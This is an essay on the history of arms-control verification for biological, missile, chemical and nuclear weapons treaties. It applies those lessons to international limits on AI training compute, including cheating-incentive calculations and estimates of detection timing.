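In 1973, the year after signing the convention, Soviet leaders approved a new network of laboratories and factories called Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. It worked alongside older military laboratories. Its scientists studied anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons and bred strains that resisted antibiotics. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in several months of wartime production. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later estimated that 60,000 people had worked in the whole programme at its height.

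The first public sign of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program was an accident on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980 but had no right to inspect the site. When Soviet doctors presented the tainted meat explanation in the United States in 1988, several scientists there found it plausible.

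By then other accusations had made the evidence harder to judge. In 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin, "yellow rain", to its allies in south-east Asia. Outside scientists examined samples and found that they were mostly bee droppings. The United States was probably wrong about yellow rain, though it was right about Sverdlovsk, and the convention gave it no way to settle either case.

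Proof began to come from inside the programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly to avoid weakening him. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw strong signs of weapons work and heard evasive explanations. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty, and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been that day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

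Outsiders had grounds for suspicion four years after the treaty took effect, but they did not get an insider's testimony until 14 years after, or an admission until 17 years after. The programme's size did not expose it, because satellites could photograph the buildings but not show what people were doing in them.

Inspectors might have exposed the Soviet program sooner, though still not quickly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN gave its inspectors in Iraq far greater powers than any state would accept voluntarily. They visited the Al Hakam plant that year, and Iraq told them it made animal feed. Iraq did not concede that it had produced germ weapons until July 1995, after inspectors showed that it had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. A defector revealed much of the rest the following month. Four years is still much better than 14, and Soviet planners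 who expected such visits would probably have had to work on a smaller scale.

The lack of inspections also made it harder for honest states to prove they were complying. Soviet scientists heard from their superiors that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites on an exchange visit and found no weapons programme. He left for the United States the following year.

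### Distinguishability and integration

Daley uses two variables from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why biology is so hard to check. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how similar the two development routes are, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian plant. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one activity will see many others that have nothing to do with the treaty, along with trade secrets and military weaknesses. A verifier needs more access when distinguishability is low, and granting access is riskier for the host when integration is high.

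| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian? | How widely used? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, 1922 | Yes | Widely | Limits that each side checked with its own intelligence |
| Missiles in silos, 1970s | Yes | Narrowly | Limits that each side checked mainly by satellite |
| Nuclear fuel production | No | Narrowly | Peaceful use under international inspection |
| Biotechnology | No | Widely | A ban without verification |

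Compliance with a ban on biological weapons is hard to verify. The same fermenter can grow vaccines or anthrax, and a state that keeps a few vials of seed culture can grow a stockpile when it wants one, so there may be no stockpile to find. Around 1999, the US Defense Department's Project Bacchus built a small plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether the purchases would attract attention. They did not, and the plant produced a harmless substitute for anthrax. Inspections could also expose trade secrets in an industry where a single production process can be worth a fortune.

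The convention's wording makes verification even harder. It sets no fixed limits and lets a state hold any agent in quantities justified by medicine, defence against disease or other peaceful work, so an inspector who finds anthrax must also establish what it is for.

Daley places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to check, because outsiders can find the building but cannot see what its chips are doing. As in biotechnology, different uses are closely integrated, since the same machines may serve commercial customers, permitted research and intelligence agencies. A monitor who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything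 else and let the inspected party confirm what information left the building. He concedes that it is conjecture whether anyone can build such a system to withstand a hostile state.

A cap on training compute would avoid the problem of judging purpose. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would only need to measure the size of each run, whether the owner was training a medical assistant or a tool for cyberattacks. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this would make the forbidden act more distinguishable. But a cap works only during training, and only while size remains a good guide to danger. A finished model resembles a seed culture, since its owner can copy it easily and hide it almost anywhere. An AI treaty that limited training runs would still have fewer of the convention's difficulties than one that banned dangerous models by their purpose, which would have most of them.

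### Trying to add verification afterwards

Supporters of setting limits first expect better checks to follow. Members of the convention have been trying to add checks since 1991, when they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the scientific options. By September 1993 the experts had assessed 21 measures, from satellite photography to taking samples inside laboratories. They found that no single measure could show conclusively whether a site was breaking the rules, but that some would be useful in combination.

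Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text that would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have routinely visited some of these sites, with the host deciding how much they saw, and any party could have requested an investigation of a suspected breach.

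On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. According to Kellerhals (2001), Washington feared that it would endanger sensitive commercial information, American defences against germ warfare and the export controls that the United States ran with its allies. The State Department (2001) added that the draft offered "nothing new to our verification capabilities". The Acronym Institute reported that other delegations were shocked that the United States rejected the whole approach of a legally binding protocol as well as the text. The talks then broke down (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

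The American complaints that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for everyone else can both be true, because the technology is widely used and its peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart. A visitor might learn a drug company's secrets from its pipework and still miss a weapons laboratory whose staff had cleaned it the day before. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision to reject the protocol a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. That decision is harder to defend than the complaints, because Washington offered no binding alternative and the protocol would at least have given other states a right to ask for an investigation.

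The United States was not the only obstacle. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the negotiations would have deadlocked anyway, because some states had wanted all along to weaken the convention. Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on biological exports, which Western governments would not accept.

Delegates still disagree about some of the same things. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. By February 2026 they remained split on whether every verification measure must be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). The group decides by consensus, and some delegates complained that this gives each state a veto. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and in August the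 United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the second day, delegates had provisionally agreed on about 90 per cent of the text, but the session ended with only a procedural report.

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that five negotiating days remain, all in December, before a review conference in 2027. Even if the negotiations succeed, they would not bring inspectors soon. One idea for verification in the draft is to set up another working group to develop possible measures.

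President Trump seemed to break with the American position in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, thought the political signal was more valuable than the technical proposal, since no expert expected AI alone to solve the verification problem. AI might help scan public information for signs of hidden programmes, but it cannot give inspectors the right to enter facilities.

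Little came of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account of the episode, notes that Washington published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December meetings in Geneva, but held a lunchtime side event instead. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed ways AI might help states fill in their voluntary declarations, flag risky research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not discuss verification until his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking but did not mention AI.

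This long failure is due partly to technology and partly to the order in which governments acted. The superpowers observed the threshold test ban for years before ratifying it, so American critics could withhold ratification until they had better verification, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to provide it. The biological convention was already in force, with no expiry date, when its members turned to verification. A state that disliked inspections could refuse them and keep every benefit of the ban. Drafters of an AI treaty could preserve some of the leverage those American critics had by making the limits lapse or loosen on a fixed date unless the parties had adopted agreed checks. But a party that wanted the limits to end could then refuse the checks and wait for that date.

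### Did the ban reward the cheater?

The Soviet Union got an arsenal that its rivals had renounced, and it faced no penalty. On this reading, the convention led to the outcome that defenders of verification-first fear. But the further consequences they predict did not happen. The honest parties stayed in, the treaty survived, and the Soviet Union never gained a military or political advantage from its biological weapons. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and using it openly against the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation. Refusing the treaty would not have removed the imbalance either, because Nixon had given up the American biological arsenal before the treaty existed.

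An honest party could not count on any of that if the banned technology were highly valuable. An AI system that speeds up research or finds flaws in a rival's software is useful even if its owner never reveals it. Cheating is worthwhile when the likely gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and with an advanced AI system the gain could start within weeks. A breach that stayed hidden for even one year, let alone 14, might decide the contest. The Soviet case is therefore a much stronger warning about AI than its modest consequences suggest, provided that an illegal training run would be as hard to recognise as a weapons laboratory.

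Others can reply that honest parties gave up little, because they had already judged the weapons to be of small use. This best explains why Washington signed without inspections, but it also makes the convention weaker evidence for limits-first. Few governments see so little use in advanced AI, so they would be more reluctant to sign an unverified cap and more tempted to break one. The closest parallel in AI would be a system that its own makers could not control, since it would threaten its user as a germ does. But Soviet planners knew the drawbacks of germ weapons as well as Nixon's advisers did, and built them anyway. An unverified limit on such a system would need rivals to keep agreeing that it is not worth having.

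On a more favourable reading, the convention established a norm against biological weapons. CBW Events notes that these weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and credits the treaty with a major part in this. Almost every state has joined, and those that broke the rule, including South Africa in the 1980s, hid what they were doing. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States legal grounds to confront Gorbachev in 1990. If states had insisted on verification first, they would still be without these benefits, because the necessary tools and access rights are not ready even 54 years later.

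It is unclear how much the norm restrained states, since many may simply have found biological weapons as unattractive as the United States did. The norm probably mattered most to countries without nuclear weapons, some of which might have wanted a cheap substitute. It did not stop the Soviet Union, the one great power that badly wanted the weapons, and a similar norm for AI would have to restrain exactly such powers. A legal ban on large training runs could still influence the engineers a secret project would need, and give some of them a reason to report it. But the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and nobody who knew as much as Pasechnik reached the West until he did in 1989.

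## Missile and chemical weapons treaties: inspections demanded, accepted and lost

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in May 1972, a month after the biological convention opened for signature. Like the convention, the missile agreements had no inspectors, but they limited only what each side could check with its own satellites. In 1987, the two governments agreed to allow inspectors at each other's missile bases and factory gates. In the 2020s, Russia stopped admitting inspectors but promised to keep to the limits.

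### SALT I: limiting what satellites could count

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty restricting defences against missiles and a five-year agreement freezing the number of launchers for offensive missiles. A launcher is a silo or a submarine tube, and satellites can photograph its construction, which takes many months. A missile can be kept in any large shed, with its warheads hidden under a nose cone. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that SALT counted launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspections, which Moscow refused. When President Reagan proposed new cuts in 1982, the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out that including launchers as well as missiles would greatly affect monitoring. Otherwise, a government could remove missiles and keep the silos.

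The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and a joint commission met to discuss anything suspicious. The Soviet Union had added more than 200 land-based missile launchers a year in the late 1960s, and the freeze on launchers kept that build-up from resuming.

Satellite images also revealed a clear Soviet violation. In 1983 American analysts spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty did not allow one. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* lists breaches of both SALT I agreements among many alleged Soviet violations. Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar was illegal and later tore it down. The Soviet Union had never finished the radar, so the United States had years of warning before it could have become operational.

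But the freeze did not cover warheads. The United States began deploying multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. A silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. The United States gained 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher by putting three-warhead missiles into 550 silos that had held single-warhead ones. Between 1972 and 1980, the American strategic arsenal grew from roughly 5,700 warheads to 9,200, and the Soviet arsenal from about 2,500 to 6,000. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the freeze, later said he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

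Weak verification only partly explains this gap. A ban on MIRV tests would have been easy to monitor, but the United States was ahead in the technology and did not want to give it up.

Better algorithms open a similar gap in a cap on training compute. Any proposal that fits AI limits to existing checks, as one draft treaty does, has to address this gap. SALT II, signed in 1979, offers a partial remedy. Once a state had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, the treaty counted every launcher for that type as carrying them. Each side could observe the other's tests from outside, so neither had to inspect the other's missiles to count warheads. An AI treaty could similarly count every large cluster of chips as a training cluster unless its owner proved otherwise.

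### The missile inspections of 1987

The Reagan administration wanted more verification than satellites could provide. According to the Heritage Foundation, the administration replaced the 1970s standard of "adequate" verification with a stricter standard, "effective" verification, which emphasised on-site inspection. It pressed for this standard in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

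On 12 March 1987 American negotiators proposed a verification package that included permanently stationing each side's officials in the other's country. *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) called it probably the most sweeping such package ever submitted in arms talks, and reported that officials said privately it would mean 200 Soviets at between six and 14 American sites. Secretary of State George Shultz remarked that inspection was a different matter "when it comes home to roost".

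The Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting inspections. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that when Shultz raised verification in Moscow in April, Gorbachev offered a more comprehensive system than the United States was prepared for.

In August Washington withdrew much of its own proposal, dropping the monitors at missile factories and sharply cutting the number of short-notice visits to suspected sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy had demanded a ban on such visits wherever inspectors might see sensitive intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet inspectors near their sensitive bases.

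Officials denied that they had softened their position. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, they said that Moscow had agreed in July to eliminate all these missiles, while the earlier plan had left each side 100 warheads. They argued that under a total ban, a single missile would prove cheating and the factories would have to close. They were right that one missile would be proof, but the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, stayed open. It also made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile that looked very much like the banned SS-20, so the final treaty brought the factory monitors back.

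In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation, described how hard it was to settle on a verification standard. His team would find a loophole, close it, and discover another the next day. At one point the American proposals would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to a breakfast-cereal factory in case it was hiding missiles. An official at the National Security Council called this the "Fruit Loops problem". The Soviets would get every inspection right in the United States that the Americans demanded in the Soviet Union, so the negotiators eventually had to accept a system they knew was imperfect.

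Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Inspections began on 1 July, less than seven months after the signing. The United States had set up a 40-person agency for the job, and more than 230 inspections took place in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes 30 Soviet inspectors moving to Utah to watch the gates of a plant that made American Pershing II missiles. They checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk. Within three years the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to Brookings (2016).

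Glitman suggested, half-jokingly, X-raying the sealed canisters that left Votkinsk. A scientist replied that a machine powerful enough would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". The negotiators still wrote the machine into the treaty before it existed, and engineers had one working at Votkinsk by early 1990. Until then, inspectors relied on other measurements and on opening a few canisters a year. The limit therefore took effect with the checks that were available, and the treaty already guaranteed the right to use a better one.

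The system also had gaps. Inspectors could visit only the sites the two governments had listed. In 1990, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied without telling the American negotiators. The inspections ended after 13 years, by which time experts had expected the old missiles to be obsolete. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a new banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

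### Chemical weapons: from "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

In the chemical weapons talks, the United States at first held that meaningful negotiations could not begin until the parties had worked out problems such as verification, according to a mid-1970s paper by the National Security Council staff. A Department of Defense paper from the same decade already called for mandatory challenge inspections, in which a state can send inspectors to a site it suspects.

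Reagan made this demand the centre of a draft treaty that Vice President George Bush presented in Geneva in April 1984. The secret directive behind it, the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), called for "anywhere-anytime" inspection of all military sites and all sites that a government owned or controlled. The Soviet state owned practically every factory, while most American chemical plants were private, so the burden would have fallen much more heavily on the Soviets. In July the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, called the draft a setback, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say* reported that American officials still saw the Soviet refusal of short-notice inspections as a key obstacle.

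But Soviet resistance was already weakening. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) lists the concessions in order:

- February 1984: international inspectors may continuously watch the destruction of stocks
- January 1986: inspectors may verify the elimination of weapons factories
- November 1986: inspectors may check the civilian chemical industry
- February 1987: states must declare the location and contents of all stocks at the outset, and inspectors may check them
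- August 1987: states must accept short-notice challenge inspections, with no right of refusal

That autumn, the two countries also let each other's officials visit chemical weapons sites at Shikhany in Russia and Tooele in Utah.

In July 1991 the United States backed away from its own demand on inspections. With Australia, Britain and Japan, it proposed that the inspected state should have the final say over the boundary of the area inspectors could examine, according to CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021). The U.S. Army said negotiations over access could last up to six and a half days. Pentagon sources said they feared that vapour samples could reveal how the United States made its radar-evading aircraft. Martin Lancaster, a congressman who observed the talks, estimated that the proposal would cut the treaty's verifiability to 10 or 15 per cent. France proposed stricter terms, reportedly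 with support from the Soviet Union, which now appeared to want tougher inspections than the United States did.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, says that dropping the demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections helped speed up the talks. Under the final text, any member can request a challenge inspection and the host cannot refuse it, though three-quarters of the governing council can vote to stop the request within 12 hours. The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to give them access. It can also cover up secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, an arrangement negotiators call managed access.

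The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Its inspectors have since verified the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023. They have had less success with undeclared weapons. Syria kept chemical weapons that it did not declare when it joined in 2013, and attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, in Britain in 2018. Yet no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, which can cover undeclared sites. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if inspectors checked declared data centres thoroughly but no government was willing to request a search for hidden ones.

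### Did Washington expect a refusal?

The Federation of American Scientists reported in 1987 that some Reagan officials had championed chemical inspections while fully confident that Moscow would refuse them. It also said that many analysts had thought the demand was meant to prevent any agreement. The federation campaigned for the treaty and did not name the officials, so its report is only suggestive evidence.

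The 1984 directive suggests that the White House took the demand more seriously. Reagan's advisers wrote it for each other, so it had no propaganda value. It says that challenge inspections would deter cheating by making exposure more likely, and it orders a programme to protect sensitive American sites from inspectors arriving at short notice. The White House would not have needed that protection if it had been sure the Soviets would refuse. The Pentagon had also wanted such inspections years before Reagan took office.

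But the United States did little to prepare for inspections at its most secret sites. Commentators noted in 1991, seven years after Reagan's directive, that it had never held a practice challenge inspection under managed access at any of them. The U.S. Army later claimed that "anywhere, any time" went well beyond what the United States had originally intended. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which uses almost the same words, though only for sites under government control.

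Probably some officials wanted inspections and others wanted no treaty, and they did not have to settle the matter while they expected the Soviets to refuse. The intelligence agencies had little reason to fight a proposal they expected Moscow to reject. Once Moscow accepted, they had to decide what they were willing to let inspectors see, and the United States retreated from its demand. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official known for his hard line on arms control, told the broadcaster WGBH that lowering the verification standards for the INF Treaty was "unfortunate". He may have sincerely wanted strict inspection, but it would also have made the treaty harder to conclude.

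### New START without inspections

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It addressed the gap SALT I had left. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and at a missile base its inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | First inspections | From signing to inspections |
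|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 1 year |

Most of each delay was spent on ratification, and none of the three treaties was held up by the need for a new instrument. The chemical convention took longest because 65 states had to ratify it and a new organisation had to hire and train its inspectors.

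The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, according to Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Russia complained that sanctions and travel restrictions gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The State Department replied that nothing was stopping Russian inspectors from coming to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia blocks US arms control inspectors in blow to milestone treaty*. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that his conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. Neither condition concerned how the inspections worked.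 Putin later said Russia would still observe the treaty's main limits.

American officials then had to judge compliance without on-site inspections. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022. Two more would have broken the limit, and no satellite could have seen them. The State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2022, the Arms Control Association reported. The department thought Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year. It judged that any earlier excess was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

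Two years later, the department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. It added that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it "by a small number" at times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which is sceptical of arms control, called this phrase "obvious gaslighting" because the United States could no longer monitor compliance. But while Russia could add a few warheads to existing missiles without anyone noticing, adding hundreds would leave more evidence, because it would keep crews busy at many bases for months. Outsiders cannot check how reliably American intelligence would notice that work, so they still have to take the department's high confidence partly on trust.

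The warhead limits apparently held, at least roughly, for almost six years without inspections. This counts against the argument from collapse, but only where cheating brings little benefit. A few dozen extra warheads add almost nothing to an arsenal of 1,550, and the United States had spare warheads to load if Russia went further. A government that discovered a rival's secret AI training run might have no comparable reserve. Inspectors had also spent nine years learning how Russia operated its forces, and the parties to an AI treaty without inspections would start with no such knowledge.

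New START expired in February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments never made this a binding agreement. The two largest nuclear arsenals therefore no longer have binding limits, and according to War on the Rocks (2026), the great powers have little interest in new ones.

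### Testing a demand for verification

The events of 1987 suggest that offering a party the verification it demands, and seeing whether it accepts, is a way to tell whether the demand is a form of obstruction.

On intermediate-range missiles, the United States passed this test after some hesitation. It withdrew much of its proposal in August, but by December had agreed to let Soviet monitors stand outside an American factory for 13 years. Its record on chemical weapons is worse. It had proposed inspections with "no right of refusal", and it joined the convention and admitted inspectors, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

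A government may have good reasons to narrow its demand for inspections, so a fair test is whether it offers another way to get the same evidence. Britain had long advocated a more probing form of managed access, which would protect secrets but still let inspectors investigate. The American proposal of 1991 let the host decide which areas inspectors could see, so a host that was cheating could have kept them away from the evidence.

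However, accepting inspections does not prove that a state is honest. When the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections in August 1987, Soviet chemists were secretly developing Novichok agents and Biopreparat was still making germ weapons. Glitman suspected that some of the more generous Soviet offers on missiles were propaganda, but the Americans could find out only by accepting them.

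Governments can apply this test to AI before the verification tools are ready. A state accused of using verification to delay limits could invite its rival to inspect one of its data centres in exchange for a similar visit. The superpowers exchanged visits to Shikhany and Tooele more than five years before they signed the chemical convention. The state's intelligence agencies might object, but a government that consulted them before demanding inspections would be less likely to have to back down when its rival agreed.

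## A worked case: an agreement to declare large training runs

A secret AI training run might be worth much more to the state conducting it than a few dozen extra warheads were to Russia. In August 2026 Daley described a hypothetical agreement simple enough to use for quantifying the difference.

The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on chips covered by the agreement, and would let the other side monitor it. A run above the threshold would be illegal if it was undeclared or unmonitored. Both countries could keep building larger models. Daley calls this bargain weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because each side would face fewer surprises.

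National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and request managed access if they did not match. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches were serious and what the consequences would be. Daley leaves out the other countries that host chips, though a real agreement would need their cooperation.

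The bargain appeals to both sides only if both expect to go on developing AI and neither believes that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. The burden of a sudden effort to catch up with a rival's secret project must also outweigh the benefit of secrecy. Daley assumes these conditions and does not try to show that they hold for Washington and Beijing today.

### When cheating pays

Suppose one of the governments is considering an undeclared run. Let *G* be what it gains if nobody finds out in time, *C* what it loses if inspectors catch it in time, and *p* the chance that they do. If keeping the agreement counts as zero, the expected value of cheating is

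(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*

Cheating fails to pay when this is negative, which means that

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

The loss *C* includes the money wasted on the run and any penalty. It also includes whatever the agreement was worth to the cheater, since the other side would probably stop complying.

With *G* = 1 and *C* = 5, inspectors need a better than one-in-six chance of timely detection, or about 0.17. With *G* = 10 and the same *C*, they need about 0.67. These inputs, like those in the calculations that follow, are illustrative. A 30 per cent chance of spotting a hidden site would be enough to deter the first cheater but not the second. Governments could raise the penalty instead of improving detection, but they would have to raise *C* from 5 to 50 to bring the second threshold down to 0.17. As penalties, Daley suggests tighter inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access, which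 a government might gladly accept in exchange for a decisive lead.

False alarms make deterrence harder. If a state that complies still faces a risk *f* of wrongful punishment, its expected loss from complying is *fC*, and the condition for deterrence becomes *p* > (*G* + *fC*) / (*G* + *C*). A one-in-ten risk would raise the first threshold from 0.17 to 0.25 and the second from 0.67 to 0.70.

Nobody has a good estimate of *p*. According to AI Frontiers, inspectors inside laboratories and data centres could make a secret run about as hard as taking off from an airport without the air-traffic controller noticing. That may be right for places the inspectors can enter, but a cheater could hide a cluster, or spread a run across several firms or countries so that no single part looks suspicious. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a hidden site as detectable if it has the computing power of 10,000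 H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip. It concedes that this figure rests on a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. It also leaves open how governments should respond to a violation, so *C* is as uncertain as *p*.

*G* depends largely on what a government believes about AI. An essay in Lawfare describes a race whose participants expect the winner to "rule the world", though it argues that racing is a mistake. A government that shared this expectation might put *G* at 100. Inspectors would then need a 95 per cent chance of catching it in time, which hardly any monitoring system could guarantee.

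Fear of the technology, by contrast, lowers the required chance of detection, because a state that secretly trains a dangerous model is the first to be exposed to it. Suppose the government with *G* = 10 thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it would lose control of the new model and suffer a loss of 35. Its expected gain falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 35 = 1, and the required chance of detection drops back to 0.17. But a government cannot inspect its rival's beliefs, and a rival that warns about AI in public may still trust its own engineers to be careful.

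The type of agreement also affects *G*. Under Daley's agreement, a cheater gains only secrecy, because it could have trained the same model openly, whereas under a cap it would gain a model its rival is not allowed to build. Governments could therefore put a duty to declare into effect with weaker checks than a cap would need, unless they thought surprise alone could be decisive.

### When detection comes too late

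Wasil and colleagues want verification to provide warnings that are both early and reliable. A warning is early enough if

time to detection + time to respond < breakout time

In other words, the response has to fit within the detection lead time.

Suppose a cheater needs 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times as much as the largest training runs of 2024, and has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. If better algorithms later produce the same capability with a third of the compute, the run takes about 96 days on the same chips.

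Now suppose the other side takes 90 days to notice the run and 60 days to confirm it and act, or 150 days in all. It would stop the longer run 139 days before completion, but the shorter run would have finished 54 days before the other side acted.

This calculation assumes that the breakout time ends when training ends. If a state needed several more months to put the model to use, its rival would have more time to respond. A state with 30,000 chips could finish even the original run in 96 days, though its cluster would be easier to find.

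Real inspectors would detect some runs later than others, so the timing of their checks affects *p*. Suppose they check every 30 days, each check has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the run, and the response still takes 60 days. Seven checks would come early enough to stop the 289-day run, giving a 79 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Only one check would come early enough to stop the 96-day run, so the chance would be 20 per cent. If *G* is 1, inspectors deter cheating in both cases, because both figures are above 0.17. If *G* is 10, they deter it only in the first, because faster training has made the same instruments inadequate in the second.

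Detecting a violation late would do less harm under Daley's agreement than under a cap. An honest party would have missed the warning that a declaration gives, but it would still have been training its own models and making progress that a cap would have prevented.

### How fast the time is shrinking

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute a model needs each year to match an earlier model. Until recently the usual estimate was about threefold, and at that rate the 289-day run would take 96 days a year later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) used that figure and added that the price of computing power was also falling, by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence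 Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a common scale of capability and estimates about six times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, made a best guess of ten times in its February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times from models released between 2023 and 2025, but forecasts about 20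 for the following year.

| Source | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Range | Time until the 289-day run takes less than 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No single figure | 2 to 6 times | 4 to 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 times | About 4 months |
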